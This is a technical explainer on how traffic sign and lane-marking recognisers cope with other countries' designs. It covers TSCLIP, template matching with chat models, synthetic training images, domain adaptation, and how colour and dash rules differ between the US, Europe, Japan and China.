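The second experiment trained the models on images from Russia and the United States, about four times as many as in the first. The extra images did not reliably help the conventional networks. Swin-T, one of the two strongest in the first experiment, dropped from 74% to 67% on Iranian signs and from 74% to 69% on Belgian ones. It also did worse on German and Indian signs, and improved only on the Turkish and worldwide data. TSCLIP improved on every dataset that appears in both experiments except Belgium, where it fell from 79%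 to 71%, one point above the best conventional network. It reached 94% on Chinese signs, 93% on German and 91% on Slovenian.

### How TSCLIP works

CLIP contains two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers z, and the other turns a text into a list t of the same length. Training brings the two lists close together when the text describes the image. To classify a sign, the user writes a text for each class c, and the model picks the class whose text has the highest cosine similarity with the image:

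sim(z, t_c) = (z · t_c) / (‖z‖ ‖t_c‖)

This could help across borders because the text for a class can stay the same when the drawing changes. Zhao and colleagues wrote texts that combine the sign's name, the traffic rule it expresses and a description of the scene. The description covers the sign's pattern, colour, lettering and shape, its surroundings and the image quality.

In the researchers' comparison, adding rules alone raised the score about as much as adding scene descriptions alone (0.37 points against 0.35), and adding both raised it by 0.80. Rules might have been expected to help more, because a rule such as "vehicles must not overtake" fits both a European red ring and an American white panel, whereas a description of a red ring fits only the European sign.

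The larger part of the method concerns the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. CLIP needs further training on signs, known as fine-tuning, because it recognises few of them at first. But fine-tuning on Chinese and Slovenian photographs can overwrite knowledge that would have helped elsewhere. An earlier method, Wise-FT, deals with this by averaging the original and fine-tuned weights once, after training has ended. TSCLIP blends them after every epoch (one pass through the training images) and then continues training from the blend:

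θ_new = β θ_original + (1 − β) θ_trained

The share of the original weights, β, changes during training. At epoch t out of T epochs it is

β = [(1 + cos(πt / 2T)) / 2γ] × [(L_trained + L_original) / L_original]

where L is the loss, a measure of how wrong a model's answers are, and γ is a constant that the researchers set to 5. The first bracket falls smoothly from 0.2 at the start to 0.1 at the end. The second is 2 when the trained model is as wrong as the original CLIP, and it approaches 1 as the trained model improves. If the two losses are equal at the start and the trained model's loss is a tenth of the original's at the end, β falls from 0.4 to 0.11. The original weights therefore have a strong influence early on and a weaker one later, but they never drop out.

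With γ = 1, the first bracket in the formula starts near 1, so β is above 1 in the early epochs unless the trained model's loss is already close to zero. When β is above 1, the blend gives the newly trained weights a negative share, which works against what the model has just learned. Accuracy did fall during training with γ = 1, and the researchers attributed this to too large a share of the original weights.

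Blending after each epoch added 1.1 points to the score, and adjusting β according to the losses added another 1.2. With the texts included, the full method scored 3.1 points higher than Wise-FT in this comparison and 2.5 points higher in the main results. These gains are small, and the paper doesn't report how much scores varied between repeated training runs, so some of the gain could be chance.

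### What the 25-point gain consists of

Zhao and colleagues report that TSCLIP beats the "classic model" by 25 percentage points in the first experiment. That model is ResNet50, an older network and the second weakest of the six. Using the reported averages, the gain breaks down as follows:

| Model | Average accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 51.9% | – |
| Swin-T, best conventional network | 61.1% | 9.2 points |
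| CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning | 72.3% | 11.2 points |
| TSCLIP | 77.0% | 4.7 points |

The largest part of TSCLIP's gain comes from starting with CLIP, and over a third comes from comparing it with a weak network. Less than a fifth comes from the texts and blending specific to TSCLIP.

CLIP's advantage may also come partly from having seen foreign signs in its original training data, which was very large and may well have included American roads. Without any sign-specific training, it classified 27% of the American images correctly, slightly more than the best network trained on Chinese and Slovenian signs. If CLIP had already seen American signs, TSCLIP's 54% score on them does not show how a model would do with designs it had never seen.

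The averages do not weight the eight test scores equally. In the first experiment, they match a mean weighted by the number of images, so Russia and Germany together determine 53% of the result and Belgium only 2%. With every dataset counted equally, TSCLIP's gain over ResNet50 is 23 points instead of 25.

In the second experiment, the reported averages put TSCLIP 16 points ahead of ResNet50, but the published scores give a lead of 22 points with a plain mean and 23 with a weighted mean. The paper does not explain the difference. The scores for individual datasets are safer to rely on than the averages.

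### How much of the American loss comes from the signs

ResNet50 classified 74% of Belgian signs correctly but only 21% of American ones, a 53-point gap that should not be attributed to sign design alone. Turkey's signs follow the Vienna Convention, as Slovenia's do, yet ResNet50 classified only 33% of the Turkish signs correctly, so something other than the sign system must have lowered its accuracy there by dozens of points.

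The six Convention countries in the first experiment provide a rough baseline for the American score. None of them uses the American system, but their scores still vary for many reasons, including smaller differences in design. If the American score fell within their range, there would be little reason to think the American system had lowered it.

| Model | Five Convention countries | Turkey | United States | US below Turkey |
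|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 57–74% | 33% | 21% | 12 points |
| Swin-T | 69–74% | 43% | 24% | 19 points |
| TSCLIP | 79–89% | 72% | 54% | 19 points |

Every model scores lower on American signs than on those of any of the six Convention countries, so American designs probably cause an extra loss. For the six conventional networks, that loss is between 11 and 19 points relative to Turkey, and between 38 and 43 points relative to the mean of all six Convention countries. Six countries with one dataset each are too few to show which figure is closer to the truth.

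It is also unclear why scores were so low on the Turkish data. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same type of network reached about 90% on both Turkish and American signs after training on a worldwide collection without images from the test region, so the Turkish images must be readable. The Turkish data contains 43 of the 46 classes, so it may include more of the signs that are difficult for models to recognise. But scores were much higher on the Russian data, which contains 44, so the number of classes alone does not explain the Turkish result.

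Without sign training, CLIP scored 28% in Germany and 10% in Belgium, two neighbours with similar sign designs. This version of the model has no source country, so Belgium's lower score cannot mean that its signs are less like the training signs. The datasets must therefore differ in difficulty for reasons that have little to do with national differences in signs, such as the mix of classes, the quality of the images or how well the texts fit the signs.

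The mix of sign classes in a test set can by itself have a large effect on measured accuracy. Stop signs make up 23% of the labelled signs in the original LISA dataset and 48% in the test set of its later extension. A German-trained classifier that recognised American stop signs perfectly and got everything else wrong would score 23% on the first and 48% on the second, although both come from Southern California and have the same sign designs.

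Differences in cameras, cropping and labelling between datasets can also affect test results. Ertler and colleagues note that earlier sign datasets, most of them from a single country, had little variety in cameras, weather and seasons. A network trained on one of them may adapt to its camera as well as its signs. Some datasets may crop tightly around the sign while others leave a margin, which changes the size of the symbol in the classifier's input. Errors can also arise when researchers map each dataset's labels to a common list, because a wrongly merged class lowers the score even if the model classifies the sign correctly.

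Zhao and colleagues also do not report how well a model trained on American signs classifies other American signs from the same dataset, so ResNet50's 21% has no local baseline. If such a model reached 95%, ResNet50's result would be a loss of 74 points. If it reached only 80%, the loss would be 59 points, and the other 20 points of ResNet50's error would be due to images that are difficult for any model.

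### A test in which only the symbol changes

Artificial images are one way to isolate the effect of sign design. For *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) started with 14 signs cut from photographs of Austrian highways, seven round and seven triangular. They replaced the symbol on each sign with one from the current Austrian set, the current German set or a proposed Austrian redesign. They then added effects such as rain, blur or noise and reduced the resolution to imitate distance.

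Each image received the same damage in all three versions, so the versions share a background, lighting, crop and weather and differ only in the symbol. The researchers used 24 classes, 18 prohibitory and 6 warning, with an equal number of images in each. They repeated the whole process three times and averaged the results.

| Trained on | Tested on current Austrian | Tested on current German | Tested on Austrian redesign |
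|---|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian | 98.9% | 83.9% | 80.2% |
| Current German | 82.0% | 98.9% | 77.4% |
| Austrian redesign | Not tested | 75.3% | 98.7% |

Each network scored almost perfectly on the sign design it was trained on, so no set of symbols was harder to learn than another. Switching between current Austrian and German symbols lowered scores by 15 to 17 points, although drivers cope with these differences easily. For example, the "no trucks" sign shows a truck in a red ring in both countries, but the drawings are not identical.

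When the German-trained network was tested on Austrian signs, five of the 24 classes accounted for about two-thirds of its errors. The worst was "no trucks with trailers". The network classified only 1% of these signs correctly and 88% as "no trucks". The German symbol shows the whole truck, while the Austrian one shows only a small part of it. Maps of which pixels influenced the network suggest that it relied on the front of the truck, though the researchers caution that this explanation needs further tests.

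The loss may be a different size on real roads. All the training images for each sign shape came from only five photographs, and a network trained on more varied data might depend less on small details of a drawing. Four of the 24 classes had no German equivalent. The researchers built two from parts of other German symbols, used a similar German sign for the third and copied the Austrian symbol for the fourth. The copied symbol could not cause a loss, while the similar sign may have caused a larger one than a true national variant would.

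Even so, the experiment shows that small design changes alone can cause large errors. The yardstick above should be read with this in mind, because some of the variation among Convention countries probably reflects differences in their symbols. Treating all of that variation as a dataset effect would understate the total effect of foreign designs. The Austrian and German signs shared the same outlines and borders, so the experiment does not estimate the effect of the larger change from a red ring to a white rectangle.

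### Comparing classes within a country

Results for each class of sign would help to separate the effect of sign design from that of the dataset in real photographs. An American dataset can contain both stop signs, which barely differ from German ones, and no-overtaking signs, which differ completely, all photographed with the same cameras and cropped in the same way. A German-trained model should lose accuracy on both signs if the dataset is the main problem, but mostly on the no-overtaking sign if design is.

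In an invented example, a model trained on German images correctly identifies 95% of German stop signs and 90% of German no-overtaking signs. On American images, it identifies 85% and 15%. Stop signs have almost the same design in both countries, so the 10-point drop in their accuracy is an estimate of the dataset effect. Accuracy on no-overtaking signs drops 75 points, and subtracting the 10 leaves an estimated 65 points for the effect of the different design.

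The estimate assumes that poor images make both signs equally harder to recognise, which may be wrong, since blur obscures small lettering more than a red octagon. Several unchanged and several changed signs would give a better estimate than one of each. Per-class scores would also let researchers recalculate the results as if every country had the same mix of signs. Zhao and colleagues published only one score per dataset, so readers cannot do either calculation from the paper.

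Detection needs a similar test. Zhao and colleagues gave their models cropped signs, and Maletzky and colleagues left detectors out because they expected a sign's outline to matter more to a detector than its symbol. That is reasonable for Austria and Germany, but American signs differ in outline too. The worldwide test by Lazar and colleagues does not separate American signs from the rest.

Detection errors would add to classification errors. If a detector found 80% of American signs and the classifier labelled 54% of those correctly, the complete system would get 43% of the signs right.

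## Recognising a new country's signs with few or no local photographs

A recogniser can learn a new country's signs from official drawings, which many countries publish in a national catalogue. In one test, a general vision-language model given descriptions of the drawings identified 85% to 97% of the signs in Chinese and Japanese road images, without further training on photographs. Developers can also turn the drawings into artificial training images, adapt a model with unlabelled local photographs, or ask a general model what a sign is. The table shows which of the three changes at a border each method can handle in principle.

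| Method | Material from the target country | Changed appearance | New class | Changed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template matching | Official drawings | Yes | Yes, once the catalogue includes it | Only with the right country's catalogue |
| Synthetic training images | Official drawings | Yes | Yes, after retraining | Only with separate labels or models per country |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Unlabelled photographs | Yes | No | No |
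| Asking a general model | None | Often | Sometimes | Only if the model knows the country and its rule |

### Matching a photograph to the official drawing

A template has clean edges and flat colours, while a photographed sign may be faded, tilted or half hidden by leaves. Programs that compare the two by their image features often fail for this reason. Gan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking*, compared them in words instead. Their method, CdMT, relies on a chat model that accepts images, and it worked best with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It has five steps:

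1. A segmentation model, which assigns every pixel to a type of object, finds the sign in the road image. The program then cuts the sign out and removes the background.
2. The chat model receives the whole road image and the coordinates of the sign's centre. It describes the scene and picks ten likely classes from the full list.
3. The chat model describes each template by its shape, colour and composition, and the system stores the descriptions.
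4. Experts pick out pairs of similar signs, and the chat model writes down how the two signs in each pair differ.
5. The chat model receives the cut-out sign together with all these descriptions and names the class.

Steps 3 and 4 need to happen only once per country. Each description takes about 0.3 seconds, so a catalogue of 300 signs would take about 90 seconds.

The researchers tested CdMT on public datasets from Germany, Belgium and China and on their own road images from two Japanese cities. The table gives top-1 accuracy. The German and Belgian images show only the sign, so the researchers skipped the method's first two steps for those images.

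| Test data | Best of 17 methods without a chat model | GPT-4o asked directly | GPT-4o with template descriptions only | Full CdMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 75% | 89% | 92% | 93% |
| Belgium | 82% | 83% | 86% | 88% |
| China | 43% | 74% | 93% | 97% |
| Sapporo | 73% | 57% | 86% | 89% |
| Yokohama | 29% | 49% | 82% | 85% |

The template descriptions account for most of the improvement. In Yokohama they raised accuracy by 33 points on their own, and the other steps added only 3. The descriptions need to be detailed, because using one short sentence per sign lowered accuracy there from 85% to 75%. In Sapporo, giving the model the list of likely classes without the sign's coordinates lowered accuracy from 80% to 75%, because the model confused the target with other signs in the scene.

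The Japanese results are the most convincing, because the images are private and GPT-4o cannot have been trained on them. It may have been trained on the public German benchmark, which could explain part of its 89% score on it without any help. The German signs may also be easier to tell apart.

CdMT depends heavily on the chat model. With LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, it reached only 35% to 55%. All the test images came from sunny days. The researchers used random samples of the public datasets to limit requests to the chat models. Blurred signs still caused errors, such as labelling a "road closed to pedestrians" sign as a crosswalk sign.

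CdMT gives the model the descriptions of all classes at once, which becomes unwieldy with a long catalogue. *SignRAG* (Zhu, Sidhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a search step to handle 303 regulatory signs from the Ohio edition of the MUTCD. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash describes the photographed sign, and a second model converts the description into a list of 3,072 numbers. A database returns the five templates whose descriptions have the closest numbers, and a language model chooses one of them.

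This system correctly identified 95.6% of the clean drawings, which was an easy test because the database describes the same drawings. It correctly identified 82.5% of 181 signs photographed from a car in Ohio. The right template was among the five candidates for 96.5% of these signs, so most errors occurred in the final choice. The 181 signs cover only 20 of the 303 types, so the road test provides little evidence about rare signs.

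The stored descriptions leave out details that vary from sign to sign. A "50" on a speed limit sign becomes "two-digit number", so one template can match every speed limit, but other software must then read the number. Unlike a closed-set classifier, the search can also reject signs outside the catalogue. These signs tended to lie further from every template than signs inside the catalogue, and Zhu and colleagues propose a simple distance threshold to reject them. They plotted the distances but did not report how many signs a threshold would wrongly accept or reject.

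Both systems are slow. CdMT takes 1.2 seconds per sign, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 17 m. The Ohio system averages 4.0 seconds, or 55 m at that speed, and once took 32 seconds. Its developers recommend it for processing recorded images. It could, for instance, label photographs for training a faster classifier.

Template matching can add a new class of sign as soon as its drawing and description are in the database. Signs that look the same but mean different things in different countries are harder to handle. In the tests above, the researchers supplied the right country's templates, which in effect gave the system its location. If a system used the German and British catalogues together, it could not determine from a "50" disc alone whether the limit was in km/h or mph.

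### Training on images made from drawings

Drawings can also be used to train an ordinary, fast classifier. A program pastes a drawing of a sign onto a background, tilts it, changes the lighting, and adds blur and noise. One drawing can yield thousands of different images, all correctly labelled.

Cortés, Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of classifier training on synthetic data for cross-domain datasets*, tested this across countries. They made one synthetic set from sign drawings collected from the internet, adding shadows and reflections as well as the usual distortions. They made a second by placing signs in Euro Truck Simulator 2, a driving game, and recording two hours of footage in different weather and light. They then trained AlexNet separately on each synthetic set and on each dataset of photographs, which came from Germany, Italy, Croatia, Belgium, China and Spain.

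The researchers compared the models in pairs, using only classes that both models had learned and that were on a selected list of common signs. The model trained on drawings did best overall, followed by the one trained on the game and then the one trained on German photographs. Both models trained on synthetic images reached about 90%, and the researchers report a gain of about 10% over the German-trained model. A high score on test images like those used in training was a poor guide to performance elsewhere. The German-trained model had scored 98% on German test images, while the model trained on drawings had scored only 88% on its own synthetic ones.

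Some features of the test favoured the synthetic models. Cortés and colleagues looked at errors on real photographs to decide which distortions to add next. If those photographs came from the datasets in the final comparison, as seems likely, information about the target countries came from the photographs as well as the drawings. The test pool also included synthetic images. Finally, the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores), which favours models that do equally well everywhere. A model that scores 98% at home and 50% abroad gets 70%, compared with 74% for the ordinary mean.

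In an extra test on badly distorted Belgian images, the model trained on drawings had a much smaller advantage. It scored 57% on one part of the dataset and 63% on the other, against 51% and 65% for the German-trained model. The game-trained model came first on the first part, with 76%, and last on the second, with 55%. Because the rankings changed so much between the two parts, they are weak evidence for any of the three models.

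The study shows that synthetic images can help a classifier recognise signs whose appearance has changed. It did not test new classes, because both models in each comparison had to include every sign as a class. A developer could add a new class by including its drawing and retraining, but results from the United States suggest that the classifier might not then recognise the sign on the road.

In *Automated Road Asset Data Collection and Classification using Consumer Dashcams*, Sieverts, Obata and colleagues built a system for Utah from footage recorded in Tennessee. They had only 620 labelled images containing 1,578 signs from 98 classes, and half the classes had four examples or fewer. To cover 608 classes, they generated about 385,000 synthetic images from the drawings in the MUTCD and mixed in the real signs.

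The classifier scored 99.4% in validation but 47% on photographs from Utah. The right class was among its top ten guesses for 73% of the Utah signs. Both states use the same national designs, so differences in sign design cannot explain the drop. Sieverts and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, meaning that the network learned peculiarities of its training images. Most validation images were synthetic and closely resembled the training images, so the validation score did not reveal the overfitting.

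The synthetic images also varied too little, and their lighting looked unnatural. Every speed limit sign showed 50 mph and every steep-hill sign showed 8%, so a classifier trained on them may treat the digits as part of the design. The general wording of the Ohio descriptions avoids this mistake. Even hundreds of thousands of synthetic images were not enough for naming signs. The detector, however, trained only on a few hundred real photographs from Tennessee, and it found large signs slightly more reliably in Utah, which uses the same sign system, than in Tennessee.

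### Aligning features with unlabelled photographs

Unsupervised domain adaptation uses unlabelled photographs from the target country. This avoids the most laborious part of data collection, since a camera car can record thousands of signs in a few days but people must then identify each one. The usual technique, feature alignment, trains the network to produce similar features for images from both countries, so that a classifier trained on labelled images from the source country also works on images from the target country.

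*Adapting Vehicle Detector to Target Domain by Adversarial Prediction Alignment* (2021) describes the technique for finding vehicles, and the same mathematics applies to signs. A feature extractor f turns an image x into features. A second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that the features come from the source country. For source images x_s and target images x_t, the discriminator learns by minimising

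L_D = −E[log D(f(x_s))] − E[log(1 − D(f(x_t)))]

where E is the average over images. The feature extractor works against it by minimising

L_f = −E[log D(f(x_t))]

If the discriminator gives a target image only a 10% probability of coming from the source country, the extractor's loss for that image is 2.3. If the probability is 50%, meaning the discriminator cannot distinguish the image's origin, the loss falls to 0.69. Meanwhile, the labelled source images continue to train the classifier, which prevents the extractor from discarding the details that distinguish one sign from another.

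Matching the two countries' features overall can still match a stop sign in one country with a different sign in the other. *No More Discrimination* (2017), a study of street scenes from different cities, therefore added a separate discriminator for each class. Because the target images have no labels, the method has to estimate their classes. For foreign signs, a wrong estimate could move a sign's features towards the wrong class and make the error harder to correct.

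*Cross-Country Traffic Sign Understanding via Attention Enhanced Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) applied the approach to signs. The researchers trained a model on labelled Chinese signs and tested it on data from China, Germany, Iran and other countries. They added a Squeeze-and-Excitation module, which gives more weight to the more useful types of feature. The abstract reports accurate recognition across countries but gives no accuracy figures. It also describes the training data as Chinese only, so it is unclear what role unlabelled foreign images played. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much alignment helps with foreign signs.

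Feature alignment assumes that both countries have the same sign classes. If the extractor aligns the features completely, signs with no counterpart in the source country will also have features like those of source signs. Alignment may even make the classifier more confident in the wrong labels it gives these signs, because it removes the unfamiliar features that a rejection rule could use.

How serious this is depends on the countries and the signs. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) checked whether other countries had equivalents for 34 common Russian signs. Countries that follow the Vienna Convention had equivalents for 92% of them on average, or all but about three. This probably overstates the overlap for a classifier, because a road marking or a combination of signs also counted as an equivalent. Rarer signs are less likely to have an equivalent. So alignment seems better suited to common signs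 in neighbouring Convention countries than to a move from Germany to the United States.

### Asking a general model directly

General vision-language models can answer questions about a sign without a catalogue or any training on signs, but their scores depend strongly on how the question is asked. GPT-4o got about 94% right on the multiple-choice sign questions in *DriveQA* (2025), but named only 49% of the signs in Yokohama and 57% of those in Sapporo. The tests use different signs, which may explain part of the gap, but choosing among a few answers is also much easier than picking from a whole catalogue.

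Zhu and colleagues found even lower scores, both below 10%, when they asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the 303 Ohio drawings directly. Their own system answers with official codes, such as R2-1 for a speed limit. If the direct test also required codes, the models may have recognised many signs but not given the right codes.

Signs with several parts are difficult too. In *SignReasoner* (2026), the best open model, InternVL3-78B, answered 68% correctly in a test on direction, lane, roadworks and notice signs, and a much smaller model from the same family answered 54%. In *VMMU* (2025), OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 all gave wrong answers to a Vietnamese driving-test question about signs that assign directions to lanes, but a single question cannot show how often such models fail. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better.

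*GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between countries. The researchers wrote 5,053 multiple-choice questions about street scenes in six countries. They did not tell the model which country each scene showed, and many wrong answers would be right in another country. They then repeated the questions with the relevant local rule in the prompt. The table gives accuracy on perception questions for two small open models.

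| Country | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | With local rule | InternVL3-8B | With local rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 97% | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| India | 90% | 93% | 87% | 86% |
| United Kingdom | 85% | 83% | 84% | 85% |
| Singapore | 79% | 76% | 80% | 83% |
| China | 75% | 65% | 75% | 74% |
| Japan | 16% | 82% | 18% | 96% |

The Japanese questions are mainly about road signs, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the models often detected the relevant sign but lacked the local rule. Adding the rule to the prompt made little difference in most other countries and lowered one model's score in China by 10 points. A rule from the wrong country reduced accuracy, which suggests that the models followed the prompt without checking it against the scene. A system that loads the wrong country's rules could therefore do worse than one with no rules.

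Part of the improvement may come from the text alone, since the rule evidently revealed some answers. InternVL3-8B answered 65% of all questions correctly when given the rule without an image, compared with 77% when given both.

A model also benefits more from a country's sign rules than from the country's name. In a case study on school warning signs, InternVL3 identified the country from clues such as number plates and auto-rickshaws, but still answered as if the sign were a yellow diamond, which was wrong for Britain, India and China. A general model can in principle recognise changed designs and new classes, and it can infer the country from the surroundings. But cropping tightly around the sign removes most of those clues, and a model that identifies the country as Brazil still needs information about what a plain red ring means there.

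### A Japanese stop sign under three methods

This example is inferred from how the methods work, not measured. A classifier trained on German signs, a template matcher using the Japanese sign catalogue and a text-prompted model each receive a clear image of a Japanese stop sign, which is a solid red inverted triangle with white lettering.

The German-trained classifier associates an inverted triangle with "give way" and white letters on red with "stop". The Japanese stop sign has both features. If the classifier's logits are 5.0 for "give way", 4.2 for "stop" and 2.0 for "no entry", softmax gives 67%, 30% and 3%. The classifier then outputs "give way", with enough confidence to pass the 0.6 threshold in the Indian system of Mishra and colleagues. If it gave slightly more weight to colour, it would output "stop". Since "stop" is already on the label list, training on images made from the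 drawing of the Japanese sign could correct the error.

The template matcher describes the sign as an inverted triangle with a red background and white Japanese characters, which closely fits the Japanese template for stop. The next closest template is Japan's "slow down" sign, which has the same outline but a white background. A stored description of this difference would prompt the model to check the background colour, so the matcher should output "stop" unless the sign is badly faded or poorly lit. With only the German catalogue loaded, the matcher would find no close match, and a distance threshold might cause it to leave the sign unclassified.

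The text-prompted model's answer depends on the wording of the prompts. A CLIP-type model that compares an image of Japan's stop sign with "a stop sign" and "a give-way sign" may score the second higher, because most stop signs in its training data were probably octagons. Adding "a red inverted triangle with white Japanese writing" to the stop prompt should favour the right answer, but someone has to know the Japanese design to write that. A chat model that reads Japanese could instead translate the characters, which mean "stop", and newer signs also carry the English word. It might still fail to apply what it reads, as Ma and colleagues name this sign as a cue that their models often observed without connecting it to the Japanese rule.

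## Lane and road markings: national rules and lane-detector tests

Yellow lines separate opposing traffic in the United States, China and Norway. At German roadworks they mark temporary lanes, and in Japan they forbid overtaking or changing lanes. The usual lane-detection tests cannot show whether a system has confused these meanings, because they score only a line's position. In one such test on images from Beijing, a detector trained on American highway images scored 30.5, while one trained on local images scored 73.8. The United States and China share the basic colour rule, so it cannot explain the gap.

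### What the colours mean

In the United States, yellow lines separate opposing traffic and white lines separate lanes that run the same way, according to FHWA's *Part 3 Markings* (2023), the MUTCD's part on road markings. Right edge lines are white, and left edge lines are yellow on divided highways, one-way streets and ramps. Yellow lines also border reversible lanes and the centre lanes that traffic in both directions shares for left turns.

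The Vienna Convention requires painted road markings to be white or yellow, with blue as an option for some parking spaces, according to the text in Riigi Teataja, Estonia's official gazette. A country that uses both white and yellow must give markings of the same class the same colour. European states narrowed this choice in 1973 with the *Protocol on road markings* (United Nations, 1985). Its original text makes white the general rule and reserves yellow for no-parking zigzags and lines along the kerb. An amendment took effect in 2006, and the protocol had 24 parties in July 2007, according to UNECE.

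Most of Europe has white centre lines. For a system designed for American roads, this matters more than any unfamiliar yellow line, because a broken white line on the driver's left in the United States separates lanes going in the same direction. In France, oncoming cars may be on the other side of it.

Norway is an exception in using yellow centre lines. The yellow line signals oncoming traffic, and its pattern shows whether drivers may overtake, according to a presentation on Norway's marking manual from Jernbanedirektoratet (2025), the Norwegian railway directorate. *Driving in Norway*, a guide from the armed forces (Forsvaret), states that most Norwegian roads have two lanes with a yellow line between them.

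In Germany, permanent markings are white. Yellow lines are temporary and cancel the white ones while they are in place. This fits the Convention, which requires temporary markings to differ in colour from permanent ones and to take precedence over them, but doesn't name a colour. Switzerland uses orange for its temporary markings. The 1973 protocol also rules out any colour that a country uses for parking bans, but Germany paints its no-parking zigzags white, so yellow is free for roadworks. In Norway, yellow could not clearly mark a line as temporary because permanent centre lines are already yellow.

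Traffic in Japan keeps left, and white lines can separate either opposing flows or lanes in the same direction. Drivers may not cross a solid yellow centre line to overtake, or change lanes across a solid yellow line between lanes in the same direction.

China follows the American pattern, except that a single solid yellow line can mark the centre of a two-way road. The MUTCD forbids this and requires a double line. An American system that associates a single solid yellow line with a divided highway could therefore misclassify a two-way Chinese road as divided.

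| Country | Between opposing flows | Between lanes in the same direction | Other uses of yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yellow | White | Left edge of divided highways and one-way roads |
| China | Yellow | White | No-stopping lines at the kerb |
| Norway | Yellow | White | – |
| Germany | White | White | Temporary lines, which override white |
| Japan | White, or yellow to ban overtaking | White, or yellow to ban lane changes | No-stopping lines at the kerb |
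| Britain | White | White | Waiting restrictions at the kerb |

### Patterns, widths and dashes

A line's pattern usually shows whether drivers may cross it, but the rules differ between the Convention and the MUTCD. Under the Convention, drivers may not cross or straddle a continuous line, whether single or double. Under the MUTCD, a single solid white line between lanes only discourages crossing unless another rule applies, while a double one prohibits it. Where a solid line runs beside a broken one, drivers must follow the nearer line under both systems.

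Dash lengths vary more than widths. The table gives typical values for lines between lanes.

| Country and road | Line width | Dash | Gap | Share painted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10–15 cm | 3.0 m | 9.1 m | 25% |
| Germany, motorway | 15 cm | 6 m | 12 m | 33% |
| Germany, town | 12 cm | 3 m | 6 m | 33% |
| Japan, expressway | 15 cm | 8 m | 12 m | 40% |
| China, 60 km/h or more | 10–15 cm | 6 m | 9 m | 40% |
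| Britain, above 40 mph | 10–15 cm | 2 m | 7 m | 22% |

Over 30 m of road, an American lane line has about 7.5 m of paint and a Chinese or Japanese one about 12 m. A detector trained in Japan would have less paint to detect in the United States, and its training data would have included few gaps between such short dashes. Dimensions also vary within Norway, depending on whether the speed limit is up to 50 km/h, from 60 to 80 km/h, or 90 km/h and above.

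Dash length can also have meaning. In the MUTCD, a dotted line with 0.9 m dashes and 2.7 m gaps warns that a lane is about to end or leave the road. The Convention recommends dashes of 2 to 10 m outside towns but allows dashes as short as 1 m in towns. A classifier trained to recognise the American dotted line might therefore mistake an ordinary lane line in a European town for a warning that the lane is ending.

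The Convention defines a warning line, a broken line with short gaps that warns of a continuous line or a dangerous stretch ahead. Before a continuous line, its dashes should be two to three times as long as its gaps. A system that sorts lines only into solid and broken would detect this line but not recognize it as a warning.

The visibility of lane markings differs between roads as well as between countries. American rules set a minimum night-time brightness for lines on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, but authorities may exempt roads that carry fewer than 6,000 vehicles a day. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) notes that lines 15 cm wide can benefit driving automation systems as well as human drivers.

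### Studs, kerb lines and crossings

Road authorities also mark lanes with small raised markers, or studs. In the United States these can replace painted lines. For a broken line with the usual 12.2 m cycle of dash and gap, crews set markers in groups of three to five, no more than 1.5 m apart within each group. A detector trained on continuous paint may miss these markers, especially by day, when headlights don't light up the reflectors.

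Stud colours conflict more sharply between countries than line colours do. In the United States, a red marker facing a driver can mean that the car is travelling the wrong way on a one-way road. In Britain, red studs mark the left edge of the carriageway and face drivers travelling in the correct direction. The Convention recommends that studs be no more than 1.5 cm high, or 2.5 cm with a reflector.

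Lines at the kerb usually concern parking. In Britain, two yellow lines beside the kerb mean no waiting at any time, while in the United States two solid yellow lines in the middle of the road mean no passing in either direction. A system that records the colour and pattern of the lines but not their position could not tell these apart. Kerb paint can vary even within a country. American authorities often paint kerbs yellow or white just to make them visible, and local agencies may choose special colours for parking rules. In California, a red kerb means no stopping.

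Under the Convention, pedestrian crossings should preferably be marked with broad stripes parallel to the road. It recommends that a stripe and the gap beside it together measure 1 to 1.4 m, and that the crossing be at least 2.5 m wide where the speed limit is 60 km/h. Many American crossings consist of two white lines across the road. A model trained on European roads might miss such a crossing and mistake the nearer line for a stop line. The Convention allows stop lines to be 20 to 60 cm wide, and the MUTCD recommends 30 to 60 cm. Switzerland paints its crossing stripes yellow, which a model that relies on shape should handle more easily.

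The same symbol can also have different meanings in different countries. A long white diamond outline marks a carpool lane in the United States, but warns of a pedestrian crossing ahead in Japan and China.

### One yellow line in three places

A car's camera detects a solid yellow line to the left of its lane. In California, where the system was trained, a yellow line in that position separates the lane from oncoming traffic or marks the left edge of a divided road.

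| Place | What the line means | What lies beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| California, single line | Left edge of a divided highway, ramp or one-way road | The central barrier, median or verge |
| California, one half of a double line | Centre of a two-way road, with no passing from this side | Oncoming traffic |
| German roadworks | Temporary lane boundary that overrides white lines | Another lane, oncoming traffic or the works |
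| Japan, between lanes | No lane changes | Traffic in the same direction |
| Japan, at the kerb | No stopping | The pavement or verge |

In Germany, a yellow line sometimes separates opposing traffic, as it does in California. Roadworks often move one direction of a motorway onto the opposite carriageway, and a yellow line may then separate the two flows. At other roadworks, it separates two lanes in the same direction. The colour is the same in both cases, so the system has to infer the direction of traffic from the movement of other vehicles, from signs or from a map.

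At the German site, the old white lines may also still be visible, and drivers must ignore them. American rules require crews to remove outdated markings as soon as practicable, and until then crews may mask them with tape of about the same colour as the road. The training data for a detector developed in California therefore probably includes few roads with two complete sets of lines, so the detector might follow a white line across a yellow one even if it has located both perfectly. The Convention also calls for crews to cover or remove permanent lines if the two sets could cause confusion, so the problem should be worst on short-lived sites.

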